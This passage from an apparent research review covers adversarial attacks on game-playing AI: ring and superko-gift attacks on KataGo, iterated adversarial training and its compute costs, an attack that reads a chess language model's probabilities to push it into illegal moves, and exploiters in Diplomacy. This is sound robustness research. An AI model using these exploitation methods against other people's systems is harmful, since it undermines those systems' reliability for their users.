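Tseng and colleagues' training records also support this. The transformer and the convolutional control became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger, and the transformer's vulnerability showed no sign of declining later in training. The original adversary had learned to beat strong networks and did poorly against a very early version of KataGo, so one would expect it to do better as its opponents came to resemble the later versions. The trend therefore does not mean that stronger programs have more flaws in general.

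Czarnecki and colleagues' claim still holds if it is limited to players who are trying to play Go well. The spinning top must also narrow to a point eventually, because no opponent can make a perfect player score below the value of the game. KataGo's losses show that a program can be well above human level and still be far from perfect play.

### Why looking further ahead helps only partly

Search could correct the network's mistake by following a line of play until the ring is captured. The loss is then plain, so the network no longer has to recognise the danger. With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake.

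In practice, the search has to stop much earlier and use the value head to evaluate the position it has reached. As long as the ring is still on the board, the value head usually predicts a win. If a thousand lines follow a move and only ten of them reach the capture, the move's average evaluation will hardly change. The policy head can make this worse during the selection step by steering the search away from the moves that would reveal the danger.

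The capture is therefore harder to foresee when more moves separate it from KataGo's last chance to save the ring. If the search had to consider five moves at every turn, there would be 15,625 possible lines over six moves and 390,625 over eight. KataGo's search is far more selective than this, but the difficulty grows in the same way. Either player can also delay the capture by making threats elsewhere that the opponent must answer, which increases the number of moves KataGo has to look ahead.

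The adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, but not necessarily because search improves KataGo's judgement. The adversary usually models KataGo without search, so it predicts KataGo's moves less accurately as the search grows. In one test, an older version of the adversary won all its games when it simulated KataGo's full search. More search might also lead KataGo to form fewer rings without making it better at recognising danger. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who dislikes mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one.

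To test judgement directly, the team's Go expert picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits and recorded which move it ranked first:

| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
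| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An inconclusive move postpones the decision, typically by making a threat that the opponent must answer. More search helps KataGo recognise the danger in these positions. The trend is clear even in this small sample, and 500,000 visits is a feasible amount of search.

But the ten positions came from an older adversary that had trained against at most 256 visits. The finished adversary had trained against up to 131,072, and its traps were harder to spot. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by the older adversary with 25 wins by the finished one against KataGo at 10 million visits. They counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture until the capture itself. The average was 6.4 for the older adversary and 8.4 for the finished one, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

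Wang and colleagues conclude that the adversary probably learned to set traps further ahead. Another possibility is that the larger search caught the short traps, leaving only the long ones among the adversary's wins. They think this had little effect, because the adversary still won about three-quarters of its games at 10 million visits. It could have mattered more than they suggest. Six of the 25 traps in the first group were only three moves long, while none in the second group was shorter than five. Removing those six, about a quarter of the group, raises its average from 6.4 to 7.4, which is half of the difference between the two groups' averages.

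The adversary's training history supports the idea that it learned longer traps. It was capturing rings regularly after 270 million training steps, but until nearly 500 million steps it struggled against opponents that used search. In the games the team examined, attacks that worked against 4,096 visits seemed to need a gap of at least three moves, and many of the earlier traps were shorter. The adversary began to win consistently against stronger searches once its traps became longer.

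A large search can solve the short traps. In tests on the six three-move positions, KataGo solved two with 50,000 visits and five with 500,000. It failed on the last one at a million visits but solved it at 2.5 million.

In the hardest positions, KataGo fails even with far more search than this. The team picked five games at random from those it had lost with a million visits per move and found the last position in each that it could still have won. They then had it search those positions with a billion visits, about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other. It still chose a losing move in all five. Since the test used only games KataGo had already lost with a million visits, it does not show how common such positions are, but it does show that no realistic increase in search will remove the flaw completely.

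KataGo also fails to find plans that people find easy in positions without rings. Wang and colleagues built a board on which Black has several separate groups and can surround a large white group by connecting them. If White plays between two black groups, Black only needs to connect those two, and otherwise Black connects any other pair. A person who notices this rule does not have to calculate the later moves. KataGo, playing both sides, lost as Black 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues think this is because the plan is long and a single wrong reply ruins it.

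## Can the weakness be removed by further training?

Further training has made KataGo almost immune to the original cyclic adversary, but researchers then retrained the adversary and beat every retrained version of KataGo they attacked. The new attacks win less often when KataGo searches deeply, so the extra training has some benefit.

### Three measures of robustness

Tseng and colleagues judge a defence by three measures. The strictest is human robustness, which means that no opponent can make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a person would avoid. The test supposes an all-knowing observer who may hand any of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would reliably and deliberately do much better. The test requires deliberate improvement because a habit can help by luck. For example, some beginners rush to capture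 stones that are already dead, which can block an attack by accident, and they lose this protection once they learn that the capture is unnecessary.

Training-compute robustness is the price of the cheapest successful attack. For a victim $\pi_\nu$ and a target win rate $q$, it is

$$C_q(\pi_\nu)=\min\{\text{compute to train }\pi_\alpha \;:\; \pi_\alpha \text{ beats } \pi_\nu \text{ in at least a share } q \text{ of games}\},$$

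where the adversary may use no more compute per move than the victim. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on this price, because someone may later find a cheaper one. One upper bound is always available for $q=50\%$. An attacker can repeat the victim's own training, and the resulting copy should win half its games. Researchers therefore often state the cost of an attack as a fraction of the victim's training cost.

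Inference-compute robustness is how quickly extra search corrects the program's errors. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues had each victim play a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits and recorded how the victim's results improved as it searched more. If an adversary's win rate falls more slowly than the copy's, extra search helps the victim less against the attack than against ordinary strong play.

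### KataGo trains on rings

David Wu began training KataGo against the cyclic attack in December 2022. He started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's games, so the training data included many more rings of stones in danger of capture. As online players found other kinds of ring, Wu added those too, and the share of games starting from such positions rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

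The original adversary's win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million further training steps. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary by resuming its training, and it won 47% of games against a KataGo network from May 2023 at 4,096 visits. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, calls the defence "partially successful" for this reason.

Tseng and colleagues next attacked the strongest network from December 2023, which had 3.3 times as much training since the defence began. They fine-tuned the adversary again and kept replacing its opponent with KataGo's newest network, so they called the result the continuous adversary. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, 65% at 4,096 and 27% at 65,536. They estimate that the December 2023 network is superhuman at 64 visits. The adversary still won by capturing rings, but it built nearly the same shape inside the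 ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer kinds of ring that work.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, reports that Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat KataGo at 512 visits by copying this attack, because KataGo kept responding to the danger in time. He finally succeeded with a move that filled one of the ring's liberties and threatened to cut off a valuable string of stones attached to the ring. KataGo let him take the string and could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere.

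### The gift attack

The team also found a weakness unrelated to rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to capture rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones.

The trick depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. It works in four steps:

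1. KataGo has a single stone next to a group of the adversary's that is as good as dead. It adds a second stone beside the first, although this gains nothing.
2. The adversary captures both stones by playing one of its own.
3. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return. But this would restore the board exactly as it stood before step 1, so the rule forbids it.
4. The adversary uses its next move to make the captured space permanent, which gives its group the second safe point it needs to live.

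In one game described on the website, KataGo estimated its winning chances at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm. At move 344 it made the same offer beside a large group that already had one safe point, and the group came back to life. It repeated the mistake on the other side of the board at move 366, which decided the game.

KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks moves the rule forbids. But the rule rarely changes which move is best, so training may have done little to teach the network when it matters. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions.

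Search handles this error much better than it handles rings, because the loss always comes a small, fixed number of moves after the gift, while a ring's capture can be delayed long enough for search to miss it. The gift adversary's win rate falls steeply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack at one visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He could set up the positions, but KataGo did not offer the stones. He suggests that KataGo has to search that corner of the board enough to choose the move but not enough to find its consequences, which is hard for a person to arrange.

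### A defence against both attacks, and another ring

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Win rates fell faster than they had after training first included ring positions in 2022.

Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary from May 2023 against the new network. It learned to build larger, oblong rings, so they called it the big adversary. It won 56% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

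| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original, fine-tuned | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% |

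The adversaries' win rates at 4,096 visits have risen since May 2023, but this does not mean that training made KataGo easier to beat, because each network faced a different adversary and some adversaries were better than others. Against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, the big adversary won 35% of games and the continuous adversary won 27%, despite almost four times as much fine-tuning. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary happened to learn a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

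The big ring was also easier for a person to build, and Pelrine used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. Nobody has reported retraining the gift adversary against the May 2024 network, so it is unclear whether KataGo has lost that weakness or has only learned to counter one version of the attack.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's positions made up a tiny part of KataGo's training, and he could add only attacks that someone had already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried a more intensive method, iterated adversarial training, which alternates between training an adversary and training a victim.

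They began with the KataGo network from before the defence and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they first fine-tuned the victim, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. They then froze the victim and fine-tuned the adversary to beat it. The last victim, victim 9, had therefore trained against every adversary up to adversary 8, but not against adversary 9.

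With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on. It also kept beating all the earlier adversaries, so it was not forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones. Even so, the victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, although the adversaries play Go badly, and with 4 visits the victims remained vulnerable throughout.

Adversary 9 beat victim 9 in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and in 42% at 65,536. Like all its predecessors, it captured rings. The rings had changed from round to round, mainly in the group at their centre:

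- Adversary 1 kept a small living group there.
- Adversary 2 used a very large one.
- Adversaries 4 to 6 put the group at the edge of their own territory and let the victim come in and cut it off.
- Adversary 9 settled on a small diamond shape.

A person who knows how to counter one of these attacks can almost certainly counter them all, but the victim agents apparently had to learn each variation separately.

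The experiment may understate what the method can do. Adversaries 5, 6 and 8 performed poorly against victims with 16 or more visits, so victims 6, 7 and 9 trained against weak adversaries. Tseng and colleagues are unsure how useful such rounds are. They stopped when they ran out of computing budget, after using nearly all of it to train adversaries.

The defence also made the network slightly weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66% of its games against victim 9, a difference of about 107 Elo points. Victim 9's estimated rating of 5,017 is still far above any human's.

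### Attackers from outside

Adversary 9's predecessors had practised against all of the first eight victims, an advantage that a real attacker would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against only the finished victim 9. One started from the same early version as the gift adversary, and the other from the finished cyclic adversary.

The first is the atari adversary, named after the Go term for a stone or group that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many of its own stones in atari while victim 9 builds a ring. Parts of the ring are connected by "bamboo joints", two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the player can still connect at the other. When the adversary finally threatens to split a joint, victim 9 protects it, which fills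 the ring's last liberty and lets the adversary capture the whole ring. Victim 9 could have captured one of the stones in atari instead.

The stalling adversary passes for its first few moves and then attacks a ring too. When it plays Black, it relies on a KataGo setting that stops victim 9 from passing in reply, which would have ended the game and given White the win on compensation points. Tseng and colleagues expect training without this setting would have led to another ring attack.

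The two adversaries won 81% and 91% of games when their victim used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. The adversaries normally used 600 visits, but they still won more than half their games against the 512-visit victim when limited to 64, so their success against it was not due to searching more.

The low win rates at 4,096 visits are the best evidence that iterated training helps. An outsider might still train a stronger adversary, because progress in this kind of training is hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary struggled against deep search until late in its training, then improved abruptly. Both new adversaries had stopped improving when the team ended their training, and with more training they might have stayed at that level or improved abruptly too.

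Adversary 9 also beat KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had not trained against, in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The continuous adversary, which had trained against that network, won only 5% of games against victim 9. This suggests that nine rounds of varied attacks gave broader protection than Wu's hand-picked positions had by the end of 2023, though it is only one comparison, and the two adversaries differ in strength.

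### What the attacks and defences cost

Published percentages for the compute used in these attacks are easy to misread because they do not all have the same denominator. The table gives compute in V100 days. The fourth column shows the total compute used to train each adversary, including the networks it started from, as a share of the total used to train its victim.

| Adversary | Victim | All training behind the adversary | Share of victim's training | Training added for this attack |
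|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic | KataGo, June 2022 | 2,223 | 10% | 2,223 |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1,865 | 6% | about 1,700 |
| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,476 | 13% | 1,098 |
| Big | KataGo, May 2024 | 3,671 | 9% | 293 |
| Adversary 9 | Victim 9 | 7,337 | 26% | 1,005 |
| Atari | Victim 9 | 1,401 | 5% | about 1,240 |
| Stalling | Victim 9 | 2,434 | 9% | 211 |

The share in the first row is 10%, down from the earlier 14%, because Tseng and colleagues raised the estimate of KataGo's training compute to 21,681 V100 days to account for the deeper search in its later self-play games.

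The 26% for adversary 9 needs the most careful reading because both totals behind it include the roughly 6,330 V100 days spent training every adversary up to adversary 8. Victim 9's total of 28,296 days consists of those days, KataGo's original training (21,681) and the nine rounds of defence (282). The attacker's total is 7,337 days. Training adversary 9 from adversary 8 took 1,005 of them, or under 4% of victim 9's total, but only someone who already had adversary 8 could attack with so little compute.

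Tseng and colleagues also write that fine-tuning an adversary against KataGo's defended networks took 8% of the compute used for the defence. They do not show the calculation, but the figure fits the big adversary, whose fine-tuning since the original attack took 1,448 V100 days, compared with about 18,400 for KataGo's training from the start of the defence to May 2024. In June 2024, before they added the big adversary, they had given a figure of 19%.

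Nearly all of those 18,400 days went on ordinary self-play that KataGo would have done anyway. If 0.3% of them went on games from ring positions, in line with Wu's "few tenths of a per cent", the defence took only about 55 V100 days, and the attackers used about 26 times as much compute. Defending against a known attack therefore takes little compute, as it also did in iterated training, where the nine rounds of defence took 282 V100 days and the nine rounds of attack took 5,114.

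### Did the defences fail?

The defenses failed by the standard of human robustness. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could make the saving move against any of these attacks almost every time, and that no defended program could. A player who worries about the worst case has little reason to trust a program defended only against known attacks.

The evidence that attacks now need more compute is mixed. FAR AI reports that the new attacks needed more training compute than an attack on an undefended KataGo. That is true of the totals for the continuous adversary, the big adversary and adversary 9. But those totals include long training against earlier networks, and nobody has measured how much compute it would take to attack the May 2024 network from a random start. Starting from the May 2023 adversary, it took only 293 more days of training. The defence did not increase the compute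 needed to attack victim 9 when it used 256 visits. The atari adversary was winning over 60% of those games after about 500 V100 days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network.

There is better evidence that attacks have become less reliable. The undefended network lost 82% of its games at a million visits per move. With only 65,536 visits, the May 2024 network lost 56% and victim 9 lost 42% against adversaries trained specifically to beat them. But search is still a weak defense when measured by inference-compute robustness, because the defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their own 512-visit copies.

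Further training has made deep search more effective against the attacks and has closed off particular attacks with little downside, but the programs have not learned a general rule about rings that would hold for the next variation. Tseng and colleagues suggest either finding attacks with much less computation, so that a victim can train on a far larger collection, or getting the victim to learn more from each example. They also suggest updating the victim while an attacker is learning to beat it, so that the attacker has no fixed opponent to practise on.

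### Training against many opponents at once

If defences fail because the victim has met too few kinds of opponent, training it against a wider range should help. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested this by training a victim against a population of opponents instead of a single one. New adversaries then needed more training steps to exploit the victim, and robustness increased with the size of the population.

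These results come from two simple environments in which states and actions consist of only a few numbers. They also measure how long an attack takes to learn, so a better score does not mean an attack is impossible. In Go, training adversaries already took 18 times as much compute as training the victims, and a large population would multiply the compute needed for adversaries.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Tseng and colleagues mention as a possible defence, also builds up a population of policies. At each iteration it computes a best response to a mixture of the policies found so far and adds it to the population. PSRO would supply the best-response step that KataGo's self-play lacks, but in Go it would have to rely on trained adversaries, which can miss a weakness.

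### Methods with formal guarantees

Some training methods come with a proof that exploitability will shrink. The best known are based on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned per game if it had used the best single policy in all its past games. Let $r_\alpha$ and $r_\nu$ be the two players' average regrets, and let $\bar\pi_\alpha$ and $\bar\pi_\nu$ be the policies that pick one of the player's past policies at random before each game. In a two-player zero-sum game,

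$$\text{exploitability}(\bar\pi_\alpha)+\text{exploitability}(\bar\pi_\nu)=r_\alpha+r_\nu .$$

The two sides are equal because each player's actual winnings are the other's losses. Adding the regrets cancels these amounts and leaves only what a best response would earn against each average policy. A method that drives both regrets to zero therefore also drives exploitability to zero.

Counterfactual regret minimisation does this by tracking regret separately at each decision point. Programs based on it have beaten professional poker players, but those matches did not test the programs against an opponent trained to exploit them. The guarantee holds only if the method covers the whole game or a faithful simplification of it, and Go has far too many positions to track regret at each one.

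DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, uses neural networks to approximate the equilibrium of a game whose tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than that of Go. A game's size alone therefore need not rule out equilibrium-seeking methods, although an approximate equilibrium lacks the full guarantee of an exact one. Tseng and colleagues call these methods promising alternatives but did not try them in Go, and it is not known whether any would produce a strong Go program without a weakness against rings.

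### KataGo since 2024

The May 2024 network is the newest KataGo network for which anyone appears to have published a successful attack. The KataGo project began releasing larger, stronger networks that same month, so this one was no longer its strongest when Tseng and colleagues attacked it. They did not test the larger networks because they would first have had to adapt their software.

KataGo has changed considerably since then. In April and May 2025, its training site announced version 1.16.0, which supports boards of up to 50 by 50, and a set of extra networks from outside contributors. KataGo's release notes from May 2026, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, mainly cover bug fixes and better performance on Apple computers.

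A larger change is that KataGo now offers transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they give significantly stronger analysis at the same number of playouts, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. This claim comes from a supplier and describes ordinary play, and the ring attack also worked on the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained themselves. KataGo's new networks are stronger than that one and may have trained on many more ring positions, so they could be more robust. Finding out would require training a new adversary against them.

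## What happens when agents trained to imitate human play are attacked?

Opponents built to exploit imitation agents have succeeded in chess and the board game Diplomacy, but these results are harder to interpret than the wins against KataGo. An imitation agent plays roughly as well as the people it copies, so many opponents can beat it simply by playing better. A high win rate against such an agent is therefore not enough to show that it has a blind spot.

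### Three kinds of loss

Suppose a chess agent that imitates club players loses most of its games to an adversary. The agent may lack skill, since club players would also lose to an adversary that plays like a master. It may have accurately copied a weakness of the players it imitates, such as falling for a certain opening trap. Or it may make blunders that those players would not make, and only these count as a blind spot.

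To tell these explanations apart, the same adversary has to play people whose rating matches the agent's. If $W(\pi_\alpha,x)$ is the adversary's win rate against an opponent $x$, the quantity of interest is

$$\text{excess}=W(\pi_\alpha,\text{agent})-W(\pi_\alpha,\text{people with the agent's rating}).$$

A large excess means that the agent loses games that equally strong people would not lose. If the excess is close to zero, the adversary's own rating, measured against ordinary opponents, helps to decide between lack of skill and a shared weakness. With invented numbers, the pure cases look like this:

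| Explanation | Wins against the agent | Wins against people with the agent's rating | Wins predicted from the adversary's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Shared weakness | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Blind spot | 80% | 30% | 30% |

Each person should play the adversary only once or twice, because people learn from a defeat, while a frozen agent can make the same mistake in every game. The adversary should also be able to predict the agent and people about equally well. If it plans its moves with a copy of the agent's network, it will predict the agent better, and this alone could make it win more often against the agent than against people. The Go adversary had this disadvantage against people when it lost to a novice. The problem should be smaller with an imitation agent, because its network models how people play.

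If the adversary also loses to players weaker than the agent, as the one that beat KataGo did, the agent's losses cannot be explained by a lack of skill. The agent could still share a weakness with the humans it imitates, so the adversary would also need to be tested against humans. No published attack on an imitation agent appears to include such games, although one Diplomacy study includes something close.

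### Leading a chess model into an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, attacked small language models that treat a chess game as text. Each model has 86 million parameters and predicts the next move using only the list of moves so far, written as pairs of squares such as e2e4. It has to work out where the pieces are from these moves.

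The attacker plays White and tries to make the model answer with an illegal move. On each turn it goes through all its own legal moves and chooses

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\ \text{legal}}\;\max_{b\ \text{illegal after } a} M(b\mid s,a),$$

where $s$ is the game so far and $M(b\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the model gives to the reply $b$ after the move $a$. In other words, it picks the legal move after which some illegal reply looks most likely. The attack succeeds as soon as the model actually plays an illegal move.

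This attacker needs no training. It looks one move ahead and reads the model's probabilities during the game, which the adversary trained against KataGo could also do. Unlike an adversarial policy, it does not try to win the game.

One group of models learned from 16 million human games played on Lichess, a public chess site. Others learned from other data, including 8 million games in which Stockfish, a superhuman chess engine, played White against engines of varying strength, and up to 10 million games of random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity compared the attacker with an opponent that moves at random and a cooperative one that always plays the legal move to which the model assigns the highest probability. The table shows how often models trained to predict the next move played an illegal one. In these games, the model sampled each step from its four most likely continuations, in proportion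 to their probabilities.

| Training games | Random opponent | Cooperative opponent | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million human games | 25% | 62% | 65% |
| 8 million games with Stockfish as White | 33% | 26% | 79% |
| 10 million random games | 70% | 32% | 96% |
| 500,000 high-quality games (Millionbase collection) | 95% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 500,000 random games | 96% | 94% | 99.8% |

The human-trained model broke the rules in 65% of games against the attacker, but also in 62% against a cooperative opponent that played the moves the model predicted. When the model always played its most likely continuation instead, the rates were about 38% and 29%. The attack therefore works on the human-trained model, but it adds no more than about ten percentage points to a failure rate that is already high. It adds more than 50 points against the models trained on Stockfish's games and on the 10 million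 random games.

The human collection is the largest, and larger collections made every type of model more robust. Because the experiment doesn't compare human and non-human collections of the same large size, it doesn't show whether learning from people protects a model.

On test games, the models trained on the large collections predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. They can still fail often, because one mistake fails the whole game. A model that errs independently on one move in a thousand has about a 6% chance of erring at least once in 60 moves, and an attacker looks for positions where errors are much more likely.

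Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the human-trained model seemed reliable mainly because its games resembled those it was trained on. It had learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones, so it concentrated on a few sensible continuations. To test this suspicion, they replaced the opening moves, which had come from the training games, with random legal moves. The attacker succeeded in 67% of games after 10 random moves by each side, 79% after 20, and 86% after 30. Even the random opponent succeeded in 50% of games after the longest random opening, compared with 11% after an opening from the training games.

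These results support the suspicion, but the attacker could not have produced such openings alone, since the model makes half of the moves.

A further test suggests that the model often has the information it needs to avoid illegal moves. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to predict the position of the pieces from the model's internal activations, then ran another attack designed to make these predictions wrong. When this attack led the human-trained model to play an illegal move, the move was legal on the predicted board only 19% of the time. In the other cases, the predicted board was accurate enough to rule the move out, but the model played it anyway.

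The model cannot have copied these illegal moves from people, because the recorded games contain only legal moves. Club players who can see the board also rarely attempt illegal moves, so by that comparison these are blunders people would not make. But the model cannot see a board, and a fairer control would give people only the list of moves, as in blindfold chess. Many club players might then lose track of the pieces too, but Balogh and Jelasity tested no human players.

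The practical danger is also limited. A developer can remove illegal moves from the model's options with a few lines of code. The attack would then weaken the model's play only if the same positions also led it to choose bad legal moves, which the success rates do not measure.

### A trained exploiter in Diplomacy

The closest parallel to the attack on KataGo comes from Diplomacy, a board game for seven players who command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. Players write their orders at the same time and then reveal them. A player's unit may support another player's unit, and it is almost impossible to win without such support. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk, so they can cooperate only through their orders.

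In most of the experiments, a player's score in a drawn game is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. If four players finish with 12, 8, 8 and 6 centres, the leader scores 144/308, or 47%. Seven identical players average one seventh, or 14.3%.

Gray, Lerer and colleagues trained an imitation agent, called the blueprint, on 46,148 online games (*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, 2020). It learned only from the orders of players with above-average ratings. They then froze the blueprint, gave it six of the seven seats, and trained an exploiter by reinforcement learning in the seventh. Unlike the KataGo adversary, the exploiter started as a copy of its victim.

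The exploiter reached a score of at least 54%. If $v_i$ is the score of the player in seat $i$, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies in the other six seats, then the blueprint's exploitability is

$$e(\pi)=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\Bigl(\max_{\pi_i'}v_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-v_i(\pi)\Bigr)\;\ge\;0.54-0.143\approx 0.40.$$

The baseline is the blueprint's score against copies of itself, not the value of the game. With seven players, an equilibrium policy does not guarantee such a value, because the other six may work together against it.

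The number of players also makes the 54% harder to interpret. Experienced human players often cooperate to stop anyone from reaching 18 centres. If the copies of the blueprint are bad at this, any player that gets ahead of them will benefit, whether or not it has found an unusual error. The score does not show how much of the exploiter's success came from poor cooperation among its opponents.

### How much of the Diplomacy result is lack of skill?

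Gray and colleagues also tested the blueprint against several other opponents, which helps distinguish between the explanations. One was SearchBot, their strongest agent. On every turn, it takes each player's likeliest orders according to the blueprint, computes an approximate equilibrium among them, and plays its own part of that equilibrium. It assumes everyone will follow the blueprint from the next turn on. Another program, BRBot, considers the same likely orders but chooses the best response to the blueprint for the current turn.

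The researchers also invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses. Each table entry is one player's average score against six copies of the agent at the top of the column. DipNet is an older agent that also imitates people.

| Single player | Six DipNets | Six blueprints | Six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 39.1% | 22.5% | 5.7% |
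| Trained exploiter | not tested | at least 54% | not tested |
| SearchBot | 51.1% | 52.7% | – |
| BRBot | 67.3% | 69.3% | 11.1% |

Two of the world's best players scored 22.5% against the blueprint, less than half of what the trained exploiter achieved. The exploiter therefore seems to have found a weakness that strong human players do not find quickly. The comparison is not conclusive, because the two players had only 35 games against the blueprint and could not practise against it as an exploiter can.

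The experts' scores also suggest that the blueprint was much harder to exploit than DipNet, while BRBot did slightly better against the blueprint than against DipNet. For each of the seven countries, the experts played DipNet first and the blueprint second, so extra practice should have raised their second score, not lowered it. The blueprint probably did become harder for people to exploit. BRBot's results show that this says little about its resistance to a program that can compute its likely orders. (The experts and the trained exploiter faced imitation agents that played more randomly than the ones BRBot and SearchBot faced, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.)

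These results don't form a cycle like the one in Go. BRBot beats the blueprint by a wider margin than SearchBot does, yet it scores below an even share against six SearchBots, so its success depends partly on its opponent. But a single blueprint agent scores only 0.3% against six BRBots. BRBot and SearchBot may both simply be much better Diplomacy players than the blueprint.

SearchBot's games against people are the closest thing to the missing human control. It played 116 anonymous games on the website webDiplomacy, ranking 17th among 901 players and averaging 26.6%, or 30.9% if every game is scored by squares of supply centres. Against six copies of the blueprint it scored 52.7%, about 22 points more than against people under the same scoring. The standard errors are 3.5 and 1.3 points, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

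The gap is consistent with the copies making mistakes that the people on the site did not make, but it could have other causes. SearchBot plans as if the other players were blueprints, so it predicts the copies better than it predicts people, and Gray and colleagues attribute its high score to this. They also did not match the people on the site to the blueprint's playing strength. Because SearchBot was trying to play well in general, its games also don't show how the trained exploiter would have done against people.

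### Adding search, and copying a program

SearchBot improves on the blueprint by looking ahead, so it is not a pure imitation agent. Search made the experts much less successful. They scored only 5.7% against SearchBot, well below an even share. In the one-turn games that SearchBot solves, the blueprint alone was only slightly less exploitable than a player that picked at random among 50 plausible sets of orders.

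Gray and colleagues trained a fast network to imitate SearchBot's games against itself, then trained an exploiter against this clone. The exploiter scored at least 42%. Nobody trained an exploiter directly against SearchBot, which takes at least a minute per turn. The clone is also an imitation agent, but it copies a program that experts could not beat, so its weaknesses may not come from human play.

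Gray and colleagues think SearchBot is almost certainly far less exploitable than its clone. If they are right, imitation introduced much of the clone's weakness, which would be good evidence that a copy can be easier to exploit than the original. But the only trained exploiter played against the clone, so SearchBot's own exploitability has not been measured.

### Weak attacks and abandoned games

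In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) attacked a different Diplomacy network that imitates people. Their attacker samples possible orders for itself and likely orders for its opponents. It estimates the value of each combination with a value network, then plays the orders with the highest average value.

Anthony and colleagues first built an attacker using a value network trained on the results of human games, but it performed poorly. It scored only 15.8% against six copies of the imitation network, barely more than the 14.3% that an even split among seven players would give. They think the value network's predictions were wrong for games between copies because it had learned how games turn out when people finish them. Using a value network from an agent trained by reinforcement learning gave stronger attacks. A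 developer who had tried only the first attack could have concluded that the imitation network was hard to exploit.

If their explanation is correct, the same position has a different value when people play on from it than when the imitation agents do, so the agents must differ from people in ways that affect the result. The agents need not be making elementary blunders, since many small differences could have the same effect.

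Anthony and colleagues compared the imitation network with agents they had trained further with reinforcement learning. When the attacker could sample only a few of its opponents' likely orders, the imitation network was more exploitable than the agents from two of the three training methods. With the strongest attack on each agent, it was less clear which were more exploitable. The strongest attacks on the further-trained agents still reached a win rate of 48%.

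Both Diplomacy teams found that their imitation agents were hardest to exploit when they played somewhat unpredictably instead of nearly always choosing the most likely orders. This makes sense in a game with simultaneous moves, where opponents can prepare for a predictable player's orders. In the chess experiments, however, the human-trained model played more illegal moves when it chose among several continuations. The way an imitation agent uses its predictions to choose moves can therefore affect an attack as much as what it learned.

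Anthony and colleagues' network learned one error directly from the human records. Some people abandon online games, and their units then hold their positions for every remaining turn. The network sometimes did the same, ordering all its units to hold until the game reached its time limit. As a result, it won 99.2% of its games against opponents that moved at random, rather than all of them. Anthony and colleagues suspect that it learned to do this because its input included the orders from recent turns, which allowed it to detect and continue a pattern of holding.

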